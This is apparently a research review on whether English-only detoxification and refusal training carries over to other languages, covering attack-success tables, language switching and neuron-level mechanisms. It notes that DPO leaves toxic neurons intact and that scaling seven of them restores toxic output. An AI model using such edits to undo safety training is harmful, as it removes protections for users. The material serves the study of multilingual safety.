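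Overall, a language's share of web text best predicted how much it gained. The paper reports a correlation between −0.4 and −0.6 for every model except the two Aya models, but the figure for the chat version of Gemma 2 is −0.30. Sentence similarity predicted gains well only in the base version of Gemma 2, and in Aya Expanse the more similar languages gained less. Language family, location and grammar had no statistically significant effect in any model.

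The paper describes the web-text correlations for models other than Aya as significant at the 1% level, but with one data point for each of the 16 non-English languages, a rank correlation of −0.40 would have a p-value of about 0.12. The calculation presumably used several data points per language. Since those aren't independent, the result is less certain than the reported significance level implies.

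It isn't clear why the Aya models are different. Cohere deliberately trained them on 23 languages, so Common Crawl may be a poor guide to their training data. But the share of each language in the Aya Collection, which Cohere is known to have used, was no better as a predictor (−0.10 and 0.08).

These results don't directly contradict those of Li and colleagues, because the two teams reported correlations for different models and measured similarity differently. Neplenbroek and colleagues took the average cosine similarity between sentences and their translations. This average can be high just because a model represents all sentences in similar ways, whereas the retrieval test used by Li and colleagues is passed only if the right translation is closer than the 199 wrong ones. The teams also seem to have measured the gain differently. If one language's toxicity falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and another's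 from 0.4 to 0.2, both have halved, but the first has fallen by 0.3 and the second by 0.2.

The ranking of languages can be unstable. Dutch, for example, was among the languages that gained most in mGPT, yet Neplenbroek and colleagues found weak detoxification in Dutch on average across their models. They suggest this is because Dutch has relatively little training data. That isn't convincing, because Dutch has more text online than Swedish, which they list among the languages with good transfer.

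### Does refusal follow the same pattern?

For refusal, Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the abliterated Llama 3.1 8B separately on each of the 12 RefusEU languages and tested every version in all 12. This gives 132 measurements of transfer from one language to another, whereas most studies use only English as the source. In the next table, the third column shows the average attack success rate in the other 11 languages after training on the row's language. The fourth shows the average rate in the row's language after training on each of the other 11.

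| Language | Before training | Used for training: rate in the others | Used only for testing: rate in this language | Harm removed in this language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.7% | 2.7% | 12.8% | 83% |
| French | 49.7% | 3.7% | 7.0% | 86% |
| German | 26.2% | 6.2% | 7.8% | 70% |
| Polish | 79.0% | 8.6% | 9.9% | 87% |
| Czech | 58.8% | 8.9% | 7.9% | 87% |
| Spanish | 73.5% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 89% |
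| Italian | 64.3% | 11.4% | 10.4% | 84% |
| Slovenian | 58.2% | 11.6% | 9.9% | 83% |
| Slovak | 62.1% | 11.7% | 11.1% | 82% |
| Portuguese | 70.2% | 12.1% | 7.0% | 90% |
| Lithuanian | 41.9% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 67% |
| Latvian | 53.9% | 22.0% | 17.6% | 67% |

English was the best language to train on, followed closely by French. Lithuanian and Latvian were the worst, and they were usually also the hardest to protect by training on another language.

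German ends up with one of the lowest attack success rates, but the abliterated model gave few harmful answers in German to begin with. Relative to its starting rate, German improved less than any language except the two Baltic ones.

Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. Training on English left an attack success rate of 6.2% in Latvian, a reduction of 89%, while training on Latvian left 35.0% in English, a reduction of only 53%. The same was true of Lithuanian and Slovenian, where English training left rates of 3.4% and 2.1%, but training on those languages left 26.6% and 18.2% in English. Language family, shared vocabulary and cosine similarity are the same in both directions, so none of them can explain this difference on its own. The amount of pretraining text could, because Llama 3.1 was pretrained on far more English than Latvian. The quality of the training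 examples may also contribute.

### Do related languages help each other?

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that transfer works better between related languages, and some pairs fit this pattern. Training on Spanish left 1.9% in Portuguese, and training on Portuguese left 2.1% in Spanish. Training on Polish left 5.6% in Czech, and training on Czech left 3.9% in Polish.

But training on a closely related language does not always work best. Lithuanian and Latvian are each other's closest living relatives, yet training on one left rates of 13.8% to 18.0% in the other, several times the rates that English training left in them. In Italian, training on French left a rate of 13.4% and training on Portuguese left 13.9%, whereas training on Slovenian, a much more distant language, left 7.0%.

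Across all the languages, the attack success rate averaged 7.6% after transfer within a branch (Germanic, Romance, Slavic or Baltic) and 11.0% after transfer between branches. Much of that difference comes from Lithuanian and Latvian, which do badly in almost every pairing and have only one relative each in the data. Among the eight Romance and Slavic languages, the averages are 7.3% within a branch and 8.2% between the two. Each pair's result comes from a single training run, so a difference of about one point is weak evidence that relatedness helps.

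### The order changes with the model

If the gain depended mainly on the language, the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 should agree on which languages gain most from English-only training. They agree only loosely:

| Language | 8B: attack success after English only | Harm removed | 70B: attack success after English only | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.4% | 99% | 0.2% | more than 99% |
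| Polish | 2.0% | 97% | 2.1% | 98% |
| French | 4.3% | 91% | 0.4% | 99% |
| Czech | 2.4% | 96% | 3.2% | 95% |
| Slovak | 3.6% | 94% | 13.5% | 81% |
| Latvian | 6.2% | 89% | 7.5% | 87% |
| Slovenian | 2.1% | 96% | 19.8% | 73% |

The rank correlation between the two models in harm removed is only 0.33 across the 11 languages. Slovenian went from fourth-best to worst, and French from second-worst to second-best. Some of this reordering is noise, since many of the 8B rates are within a few points of one another.

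Czech and Slovak are largely mutually intelligible, so ancestry, script and grammar would all predict similar results. But after training, the 70B model's attack success rate was four times as high in Slovak as in Czech. The larger amount of Czech text online may explain the difference, although Latvian, with fewer than two million speakers, also did better than Slovak.

### Reward models

Wu and colleagues looked for similar patterns in reward models and found none. English was usually the best language for training a reward model, and a source language that worked well for one target language tended to work well for others. The team tried to explain the ranking in several ways:

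- The amount of text in each language in the base model's pretraining data did not match it, and neither did the number of examples for supervised fine-tuning or of human ratings.
- Script was inconclusive. Russian, the only language of the six not written in the Latin alphabet, was a poor source overall, but there was no clear trend.
- Family did not match either. In the reinforcement-learning experiment, the reward model that helped English summaries most was the Vietnamese one.
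- A reward model's accuracy on human ratings in the target language gave almost the wrong order as often as the right one (a rank correlation of 0.1, where 1 is perfect agreement).

They also tested 123 sound and grammar features from the World Atlas of Language Structures, a reference database. For each feature, they checked whether language pairs that share it had higher win rates than pairs that don't. Four features passed the usual 5% significance threshold. Chance alone would produce about six, so there is no sign here that grammatical similarity matters.

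With six languages, though, only a very strong effect would have stood out.

### Training in many languages at once

Safety training in English alone may be too narrow to transfer well to some languages. Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages, including English, and tested them in 16 more that were not in the safety training. The table shows attack success on translated prompts, with English excluded from the averages.

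| Model | 43 trained languages, before → after | Harm removed | 16 held-out languages, before → after | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 89% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 79% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 88% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 88% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 87% |

The held-out languages gained almost as much as the trained ones. Many of them have close relatives in the training data, such as Bosnian (Croatian and Serbian), Catalan (Spanish) and Luxembourgish (German). Similarity to trained languages can't be the whole explanation, because Basque, Georgian and Welsh have no close relatives in the training data and also improved. For Apertus-8B, attack success fell from 13.7% to 1.7% in Basque, from 13.7% to 1.3% in Georgian and from 9.3% to 1.3% in Welsh.

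Part of these gains may come from extra caution. In the same model, refusals of harmless requests rose from 3.4% to 12.3% in Basque and from 3.4% to 10.2% in Welsh. In Georgian they hardly changed, going from 5.6% to 5.3%, which makes the Georgian result more impressive.

Hausa and Zulu account for most of the remaining gap between held-out and trained languages in Apertus-8B. Attack success fell only from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa and from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu. Without them, the held-out average after training would be 1.4%, close to the 1.1% in the trained languages. The training data included Swahili, a distant relative of Zulu, but this didn't help Zulu much in this model. In Llama 3.1 8B, Zulu's rate fell much further, from 26.9% to 6.4%.

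Including a language in the training data didn't guarantee a good result either. Olmo-3-7B was trained on Amharic examples, yet its attack success rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. One possible reason is that its Amharic had been too poor to produce useful answers and the training improved it.

The experiment had no English-only version, so it can't show how much of the transfer came from English. But 16 languages improved without any safety examples of their own, which is hard to explain if models learn refusal entirely separately in each language.

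### Why the predictors are so hard to separate

The main obstacle is that the predictors overlap. Spanish, French and German have plenty of text online, use the Latin alphabet, share many word fragments with English and are related to it. Hindi uses another script, shares few fragments with English and has much less text online. In the raw version of Gemma 2, five of the six predictors had correlations between −0.46 and −0.67, and no analysis of 16 languages could reliably separate their effects.

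The samples are also very small. The 95% confidence interval for Li and colleagues' correlation of 0.73 runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Even if the true correlation were 0.5 in every model, studies of 16 languages could produce correlations anywhere from 0 to 0.8. The disagreement between the two detoxification studies could therefore be partly due to chance.

Even these numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because languages are not independent data points. Seven of the 16 are Romance or Germanic, and in mGPT they cluster tightly at the top. A correlation can then come largely from the difference between that group and the other nine languages, and any property that separates the two will appear to predict the gain.

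Two of the predictors, the amount of pretraining text in a language and the similarity of its representations to those of English, may be steps in one process. Li and colleagues suggest that more text brings the representations closer to those of English, and that this closeness lets the training transfer. If so, asking which predictor correlates better with transfer doesn't reveal much. A direct test would be to pretrain copies of a small model with different amounts of Hindi, give each the same English DPO, and compare the results in Hindi. None of these teams did this.

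Testing languages for which relatedness to English and the amount of online text predict different gains could be an easier way to learn which matters more. Afrikaans and Frisian are close to English but have little text online, while Japanese has a great deal of text but very little in common with English. If Afrikaans gained as much as German, that would suggest relatedness matters more, whereas a gain as small as Hindi's would point to the amount of text.

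The English-only DPO experiments on toxicity and refusal together cover 21 languages, including English, and 16 are Indo-European. The other five are Arabic, Chinese, Indonesian, Japanese and Korean. Each is the only language from its family in the data, so the family's effect can't be separated from the peculiarities of that language. The experiments leave out Afrikaans, Frisian, Turkish, Vietnamese, Thai, Finnish and Hungarian, all South Asian languages except Hindi, and all languages of sub-Saharan Africa. If the amount of pretraining text matters as much as the better correlations suggest, the missing languages are mostly those in which English-only training would work worst.

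## Do models still answer fluently and in the user's language afterwards?

Models often, but not reliably, still answer fluently and in the user's language. After English-only refusal training, Llama 3.1 70B still answered almost every request in the user's language, but the 8B version answered fewer than a quarter of Slovak requests in Slovak. English detoxification has made models' text somewhat less fluent and made some models switch languages more often. Neither kind of training has changed scores on knowledge tests much.

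### How a low harm score can mislead

Instead of a harmful answer, a Slovenian speaker might get a clear refusal in Slovenian, a refusal in English, the question repeated back, or gibberish. Most safety tests would count all four as harmless.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, examined whether "harmless" answers were real refusals. They gave ten finished models harmful requests along with a web page that would help fulfil them. In one test, the models had to answer in the language of the page, and an automated judge sorted a sample of the harmless answers. For four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 40.0% of the sampled answers in Chinese and Hindi were real refusals, and 51.5% were unusable or declined because of language difficulties. In Igbo and Swahili, 17.9% were real refusals, and 79.2% were unusable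 or declined because of language difficulties. For the larger and commercial models, at least 70% were real refusals in every language.

No human checked the sorting, and some vague answers may have been deliberate evasions. If no vague answers count as failures, the 51.5% drops to 34.5%. But a second test, with translated requests, supports the same conclusion. The small models' harm rate averaged 64.3% in English and 52.7% in four low-resource languages, while refusals stayed at about a quarter of all answers. Failed answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, so the models looked safer largely because they were less competent.

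### Fluency and variety after detoxification

The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which depends on how predictable a text is to a separate language model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) )

Here p is the probability that the scoring model gives to each of the N word fragments in the continuation y, given the prompt x and the fragments before it. A perplexity of 20 means the scoring model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among 20 equally likely fragments. Lower values usually mean more fluent text.

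Li and colleagues measured perplexity and diversity, the share of distinct words in the continuations, before and after English DPO. The figures are averages over 17 languages, including English.

| Model | Perplexity | Rise | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 18.7 → 23.7 | 26% | 0.520 → 0.487 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 18.6 → 25.4 | 37% | 0.518 → 0.522 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 19.1 → 21.6 | 13% | 0.513 → 0.520 |
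| Llama 2 (7B) | 14.3 → 17.0 | 19% | 0.569 → 0.530 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 16.3 → 19.9 | 22% | 0.527 → 0.475 |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 15.8 → 18.3 | 16% | 0.509 → 0.428 |

mGPT and the small BLOOM had the largest drops in both toxicity and fluency. Some of the fluency drop is probably an artefact of the test. More hostility is the predictable continuation of a hostile opening, so a polite change of subject scores as less fluent even if it is well written.

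Neplenbroek and colleagues avoided this problem by testing fluency on harmless sentences such as "The door was already open." English DPO still made both Aya models less fluent in other languages, so at least part of the loss of fluency is real.

Diversity fell in Aya 23 in the first study but rose after DPO in the second. The studies used different prompts and defined diversity differently. Neplenbroek and colleagues counted only distinct words that had not appeared in the prompt. A model that stops repeating its prompt would score higher on that measure but not necessarily on the other, which may explain the conflicting results.

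Diversity matters because repetitive text is easy to predict, so it can score well on perplexity and appear fluent. SFT on clean English text, which failed to reduce toxicity, lowered the perplexity of continuations in other languages but also made them less varied and more often in the wrong language. SFT would have looked better than DPO if perplexity had been the only measure.

### Knowledge and everyday writing

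Li and colleagues tested BLOOM-7.1B on three multiple-choice benchmarks in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese. No score moved by more than 0.7 points after English DPO. But the scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, had little room to fall, because they started at 27% to 29% and guessing gives 25%.

Krasnodębska and colleagues' refusal experiment gives better evidence, because the models had more knowledge to begin with. After English-only training, the 8B model's average across eleven languages on Global MMLU, a translated version of the same test, stayed at 52.4%. The 70B model's average went from 73.0% to 72.9%. Scores in Chinese and Korean, which are not RefusEU languages, also changed by less than half a point.

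These scores can't show whether a model still writes well, since it only has to pick one of four options. They also leave out Slovak, Slovenian and Latvian.

On short writing tasks, such as rephrasing a text or making a polite request, the results were worse. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5. In the low-resource languages, the 8B model's score for correctness fell from 2.05 to 1.14 after English-only training. The 70B model's fell from 4.15 to 3.48, although its fluency score rose. The exact numbers are doubtful, because several sets of scores are the same in the paper's fluency and correctness tables, which suggests a copying error.

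### How often do models switch language?

Even before any safety experiment begins, some models often switch languages. Neplenbroek and colleagues had models continue up to 1,000 harmless sentences per language and measured how often the whole continuation was in the prompt's language. Outside English, the rate was 15.1% for the chat version of Llama 3 and 58.7% for its base version. The four chat models they later trained started between 72% and 83%.

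After English detoxification with DPO, language consistency fell in Llama 3.1 and fell considerably in the raw version of Gemma 2, but it did not fall in the two Aya models. In one example, Llama 3.1 continued a German prompt with abuse in German before training. After training, its continuation was clean but no longer in German.

The drops were much larger in the RefusEU experiment. The table shows how often the 8B model answered in the language of the request.

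| Language | Before | After English only | After balanced mix of 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 88.1% | 44.6% | 56.9% |
| Czech | 82.1% | 40.8% | 82.4% |
| Slovak | 73.8% | 23.4% | 62.5% |
| Slovenian | 87.1% | 43.7% | 42.3% |
| Polish | 91.1% | 75.9% | 79.6% |
| French | 97.9% | 95.1% | 22.3% |
| Spanish | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.1% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues say that English-only training cut the share of answers in the right language by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. But in their figures the share fell by 41 to 50 percentage points, so between half and two thirds of the answers that had been in the right language no longer were.

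Averaged over the eleven languages other than English, language consistency fell from 90% to 65% after English-only training and to 66% after training on the balanced mix, so the lack of other languages in the training data can't be the main reason for the drop. Consistency in French collapsed only when the training included French. In a separate run that used only German examples, the model answered 17.0% of German requests in German.

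One possible cause is that the DPO loss can fall while both German answers become less likely, as long as the harmful one drops faster. The model could then produce an English refusal instead. The 8B model's starting version may also have been fragile, since it already switched language fairly often. After English-only training, the 70B model still answered in the user's language more than 99% of the time in every language.

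### Is the apparent transfer only language switching?

A sceptic could argue that the Slovenian harm rate fell because English training taught these models to switch to English, where they behave well, which left less Slovenian output to measure. On this view, the training didn't make the models safer in Slovenian.

In the related field of unlearning, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, taught Qwen2 7B facts about invented people in five languages, then tried to erase some of them using English data alone. Afterwards, the model answered nearly every English, German, Russian and Korean question in Chinese, and some of those answers still contained the facts. The scoring method compared each answer with a stored one in the language of the question, so it counted Chinese answers as forgetting, and the model appeared to have forgotten everything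 in those four languages.

The Aya models are the best evidence that models still answer in the user's language after detoxification. Their toxicity fell by about 40% with no loss of language consistency. However, consistency was measured on harmless prompts, and the models might respond differently to hostile ones.

Including wrong-language text hardly changes the drop in toxicity in Neplenbroek and colleagues' data either. Aya 23's toxicity score fell by 41% with or without that text, and Llama 3.1's fell by 33% with it and 37% without it.

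This second reply is weaker than it looks for Llama 3.1. The score uses the most toxic of 25 continuations, so it falls when fewer of them could be toxic. If each German continuation had an independent 5% chance of being toxic, a prompt would have a 72% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation. If 13 of the 25 turned into harmless English, that chance would drop to 46%, whether or not the English ones are scored, even though the remaining German would be as toxic as before. The average toxicity of the continuations in the right language would show whether they became less toxic, but the study doesn't report it.

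Refusal tests differ because their judges read many languages and still count a harmful answer in English as harmful. Switching language therefore can't lower the attack success rate unless the model also refuses. This leaves open whether the model learned to refuse in the user's own language.

The 70B model clearly gave more safe answers in the user's language after training, since it hardly ever switched languages. For the 8B model, the published rates allow a rough check. Before training, 79.0% of Polish requests got a harmful answer, so at most 21.0% got a safe answer in Polish. After English-only training, 75.9% of answers were in Polish and only 2.0% of all answers were harmful, so at least 73.9% were both safe and in Polish. The same calculation shows large gains in Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and French.

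It shows no clear gain in the other six languages. In Slovak, up to 37.9% of answers could have been both safe and in the right language before training, and at least 19.8% were afterwards. The share may well have risen, but these totals can't establish that it did.

The single-language runs give the sceptic some further support. After training on Italian, 78.6% of Slovak answers were in Slovak, but the attack success rate was 25.3%. Training on French cut that rate to 1.9%, but only 7.6% of answers were in Slovak, which makes the low attack rate look less impressive. Lithuanian doesn't fit this pattern, because it did badly on both measures.

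### Is a refusal in English good enough?

GPT-OSS-20B, one of the safest models in the same tests, almost always refused in English with the same sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." It answered in the language of the request between 1% of the time for German and 24% for Czech.

Refusing in English is enough to withhold bomb-making instructions, but it's a poor response to someone who writes about suicide in Latvian and doesn't read English. The preferred answers in RefusEU were supposed to explain why a request was dangerous, and that explanation only helps readers who understand the language it's written in.

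### Are there cheap remedies?

One possible remedy is to mix ordinary multilingual questions and answers into the safety training. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) describes multilingual instruction tuning as a partial fix for language confusion that requires labelled data in every target language. Results from the balanced RefusEU mix suggest that training on refusals in many languages is not enough by itself. It is still unknown whether adding harmless conversations would have kept the 8B model answering in Slovak, but this would be fairly easy to test.

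Other methods act while the model generates text. *ReCoVeR* averages a model's internal activity over texts in each language and uses the resulting "language vector" to steer the output. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng, 2026) instead raises the scores of word fragments from the desired language. This reduced language confusion without further training and kept the quality of summaries about the same.

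Krasnodębska and colleagues also tried translating each task into English and translating the answer back. For the 8B models, this gave better writing in the low-resource languages than answering directly, but the 70B models gained little.

If a model is safe in Slovak partly because it switches to English, forcing it to answer in Slovak might bring back some harmful answers. Krasnodębska and colleagues warn that enforcing language consistency can reduce safety in smaller models. Anyone who enforces it needs to measure harm again afterwards.

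### What should a transfer experiment report?

Each of these measures needs a figure for every language, before and after training:

- **Harm, with and without wrong-language answers.** For toxicity, this should include the average per continuation as well as the worst of 25.
- **Language consistency on both harmful and harmless prompts.** The report should name the languages that the model switches to and state how it treats stray English words. *TLPO* (2026), which trains models to avoid language confusion, tests both a strict rule and a lenient one, because English terms can make an answer more precise.
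- **What the harmless answers are.** Refusals, complaints about the language and unusable text need separate counts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) also rates the quality of refusals, and found that automated judges still need human oversight.
- **Refusals of harmful and harmless requests, counted separately.** *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) does this to distinguish a specific failure to refuse from a general decline in following instructions.
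- **Fluency and diversity on neutral prompts.** Hostile prompts penalise a model for changing the subject.
- **Written tasks as well as multiple-choice tests.** Native speakers should grade at least a sample.
- **The same measures after multilingual training.** Without that comparison, it's easy to blame English-only data for damage that the training method does in any language.

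## Why does English detoxification training reach other languages?

The most likely explanation is that a model uses some of the same internal components to write toxic text in different languages, so English training that suppresses them affects those languages too. In mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, Li and colleagues found 36 neurons that seem to work this way. Later experiments in English suggest that such neurons account for only a small part of DPO's effect. Little research has examined how the rest carries over to other languages.

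### How a feed-forward layer works

mGPT is a transformer, a type of model that processes text through a stack of layers. For each word fragment, the model keeps a long list of numbers, x, known as the residual stream. Every layer adds something to this list, and its final version determines the probabilities for the next fragment. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier fragments, and a feed-forward part (also called an MLP) processes the result.

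The feed-forward part consists of thousands of neurons working side by side. Li and colleagues write its output as a sum over them, here with simpler symbols:

MLP(x) = Σⱼ σ(kⱼ · x) vⱼ

kⱼ is the key vector of neuron j, and vⱼ is its value vector. The dot product kⱼ · x is large when the residual stream contains the pattern that the neuron detects. σ is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into numbers close to zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which sets how much of the value vector the layer adds to x.

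A value vector makes some words more likely and others less likely. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, express the direct effect of one neuron on the probability of a word w as

p(w) ∝ exp(e · x) · exp(a e · v)

where e is the vector that represents the word and a is the neuron's activation. If a is 2 and e · v is 0.5, the neuron multiplies the word's weight by about 2.7, before the model rescales all the weights into probabilities.

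One neuron can therefore promote the same topic in several languages. Suppose its value vector matches the words for "sex" in Spanish, Malay and Russian. When the neuron is active, it multiplies the weights of all three words. In a Spanish sentence, though, the rest of the model gives the Malay and Russian words almost no chance to begin with, so only the Spanish one is likely to appear.

### Finding the neurons

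mGPT has 24 layers of 8,192 neurons, or 196,608 in total. To find those involved in toxicity, Li and colleagues first trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's internal state. They ran about 160,000 English online comments through mGPT and fitted a single vector that separates the toxic comments from the others.

The probe classified 94.3% of held-out comments correctly, but about 90% of the comments were non-toxic, so a classifier that always guessed "non-toxic" would have scored about 90%. On a separate test set, the probe's area under the ROC curve was 0.862, which means it would score a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one 86% of the time.

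The team then kept the 100 value vectors whose directions were most similar to the probe's. Since a value vector has an effect only when its neuron is active, they gave mGPT hostile English prompts from RTP-LX and measured each neuron's average activation over the next 20 word fragments. Thirty-six of the 100 neurons had a positive average.

So far this is only a correlation. A probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use when it writes.

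Li and colleagues calculated which words each of the 36 neurons' value vectors promotes most. Some of the lists are multilingual. One includes "sex", "seks", "sexo" and a Russian equivalent, and another has words for disaster, failure and violation in English, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. But the team gave no toxic theme for 16 of the 36 neurons, some of which promote single capital letters or common word endings.

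Even the neurons with a theme promote some harmless words. One that the team labelled as sexual mostly promotes ordinary words for "woman", "girl" and "female" in about ten languages. Others promote "gay" and "lesbian" alongside pornographic terms. Suppressing these neurons could make harmless mentions of women or gay people less likely.

### What happens when the neurons are changed directly?

To test for cause and effect, Li and colleagues added 5 to the activations of four neurons linked to sexual content while mGPT was generating text. The model's continuations of "I want to" became obscene in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

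In a larger test, they pushed down all 36 neurons on RTP-LX prompts in 17 languages. The average toxicity score fell from 0.175 to 0.032, or by 82%. English DPO had reduced the average score of mGPT's continuations by a similar proportion, from 0.121 to 0.028. (The starting points differ because the model always chose the most probable next fragment in the neuron test, whereas the DPO test used random sampling.)

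This is good evidence that neurons chosen using only English data can influence toxicity in other languages. The result would be hard to explain if mGPT produced toxic text through separate mechanisms in each language.

However, the study doesn't report the effect of making the same change to 36 randomly chosen neurons. It also doesn't report how fluent the text was afterwards, which matters because nonsense would also get a low toxicity score. And because the team chose how much to change the neurons, the test shows that changing them can lower toxicity scores, but not whether DPO works through them.

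Because the search used English data, it could also have missed neurons that promote abuse only in another language, such as Korean. The low toxicity after the intervention suggests that such neurons matter little in mGPT, but only if the generated text still made sense.

### What did DPO do to these neurons?

Li and colleagues then compared the activations of the 36 neurons before and after English DPO, using hostile prompts in all 17 languages. The average activation was positive in many languages before training and fell in every language afterward. They conclude that DPO detoxifies other languages by suppressing these multilingual neurons.

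The results fit that explanation, but the drop in activations could also be a result of the cleaner text rather than its cause. The team measured activations over the 20 fragments the model wrote after each prompt. If DPO had made the text cleaner by some other route, the neurons would have had less toxic text to respond to, and their activations would have fallen anyway. Running the same text through the model before and after DPO would avoid this problem.

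The explanation could also account for why SFT on clean text fails to detoxify models. The rejected continuations in DPO should activate the toxic neurons, and making those continuations less probable would reduce the activations. Clean text barely activates the same neurons, so SFT would hardly change them. This prediction is plausible, but none of these studies compared the neurons' activations after SFT and after DPO.

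### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose the residual stream has only two numbers and two neurons promote abuse. The first neuron has the key (1, 0) and responds to hostile prompts in every language. The second has the key (0, 1) and responds only in languages other than English. Each neuron's activation is the dot product of its key and the residual stream, or zero if that is negative.

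English training shrinks the shared neuron's key to (0.1, 0). English prompts don't activate the language-specific neuron, so training leaves it unchanged. A language is "well aligned" here if the model represents prompts in it much as it represents their English translations.

| Language of the prompt | Residual stream | Summed activation before | Summed activation after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
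| English | (2, 0) | 2.0 + 0 = 2.0 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 | 90% |
| Well aligned with English | (1.8, 0.5) | 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3 | 0.18 + 0.5 = 0.68 | 70% |
| Poorly aligned with English | (0.5, 1.6) | 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1 | 0.05 + 1.6 = 1.65 | 21% |

Training cuts the shared neuron's activation by 90% in every language. Toxicity falls only a little in the poorly aligned language because most of its toxic output comes from the other neuron. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why toxicity fell more in languages with higher sentence-retrieval accuracy.

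The shrinking key is a simplification, since DPO seems to leave keys almost unchanged in real models.

### DPO leaves the capacity for toxic text in place

Lee and colleagues created the English preference pairs that both multilingual DPO studies later used. They trained GPT-2 medium, a small English-language model, on these pairs and tested it on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. After training, the model continued "You are such a piece of" with "work" instead of an expletive.

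Training barely changed the weights. Every set of weights, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before training. But the toxic neurons were much less active, because their input had changed. Many tiny adjustments in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, away from the patterns that the toxic keys detect.

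The invented example can be changed so that training subtracts 1.8 from the first number in every residual stream instead of shrinking the key. The summed activation then falls by 90% in English, 78% in the well-aligned language and 24% in the poorly aligned one, which is much the same pattern as before. This assumes that English training causes the same shift for prompts in every language, which an experiment in English alone can't show.

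To check that the model could still produce toxic text after DPO, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of only seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, while perplexity barely changed. DPO had therefore bypassed the toxic neurons without removing them. If other models share such neurons across languages, a similar edit might restore toxic output in many languages at once, but neither team tested this.

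### How much of DPO's effect comes from toxic neurons?

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to GPT-2 medium and three larger models, again with the same English pairs. In each model, they selected the 256 neurons whose value vectors best matched an English toxicity probe.

They then took the model from before DPO and set only those neurons to their average activations after DPO, a technique called activation patching. If DPO worked entirely through toxic neurons, this change alone should have reduced toxicity as much as DPO did. The scores below come from the Detoxify classifier, not Perspective API, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

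| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | After patching 256 toxic neurons | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |

Most of the effect came from small changes spread across the network. After DPO, 52% to 58% of neurons pushed the residual stream less in the toxic direction or more away from it. The others did the opposite, but the net effect was to make the text less toxic.

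Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that helped reduce toxicity into four groups, according to whether their value vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. Activations tended to fall in neurons that pointed towards toxicity and rise in those that pointed away from it. Patching all four groups reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect in every model, and exceeded the full effect in GPT-2 medium and Mistral 7B. These results are so high partly because the team left out every neuron that DPO had moved in the wrong direction. The patching also required many neurons, about 239,000 in Llama 3.1 8B.

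These results are compatible with the mGPT experiment, in which pushing down 36 neurons removed most of the toxicity, because a neuron can strongly affect toxicity even if DPO barely changes it. Li and colleagues chose how far to push the neurons, so their experiment shows how strongly the neurons can affect toxicity. Yang and colleagues moved neurons only as far as DPO had, to measure how much of DPO's effect came from them.

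Neither team ran the patching test on mGPT. Its result might be closest to that of GPT-2 medium, which is also small and uses the same activation function. Even in GPT-2 medium, toxic neurons accounted for only about a quarter of the effect.

### What is left of the multilingual explanation?

It now seems unlikely that English DPO reaches other languages mainly by suppressing a few toxic neurons, at least in newer models. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that English DPO made Llama 3.1 8B substantially less toxic in other languages. In English, the 256 toxic neurons accounted for only about 3% of DPO's effect on that model. Unless they matter far more in other languages, most of the transfer must happen in some other way. (The comparison is rough, because the 3% is for the raw pretrained version and the main multilingual results are for the chat version.)

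A broader version of the explanation is still plausible. Languages may share an internal direction that represents toxicity, and English DPO may move the model away from it through small changes in many neurons. These changes could carry over to another language just as well as a large change in a few neurons, if that language uses the same direction.

Moving a model away from such a direction is enough to detoxify it in English. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, without any training, and toxicity fell at least as far as it had after DPO in all four models. The change slightly reduced text quality on one measure. Another version worked nearly as well with a direction calculated from only five toxic English words and five friendly ones. All of their experiments were in English, but making the same edit while a model continues Korean or Arabic prompts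 would directly test whether the direction is shared across languages.

There may also be more than one direction. In GPT-2 medium, the team found separate directions for strong swearing, milder insults and sexual terms. About three quarters of value vectors pointed towards at least one of these and away from another. Languages could share some of these directions more than others. English training might then reduce swearing in another language more than it reduces insults, and an overall toxicity score would not show the difference.

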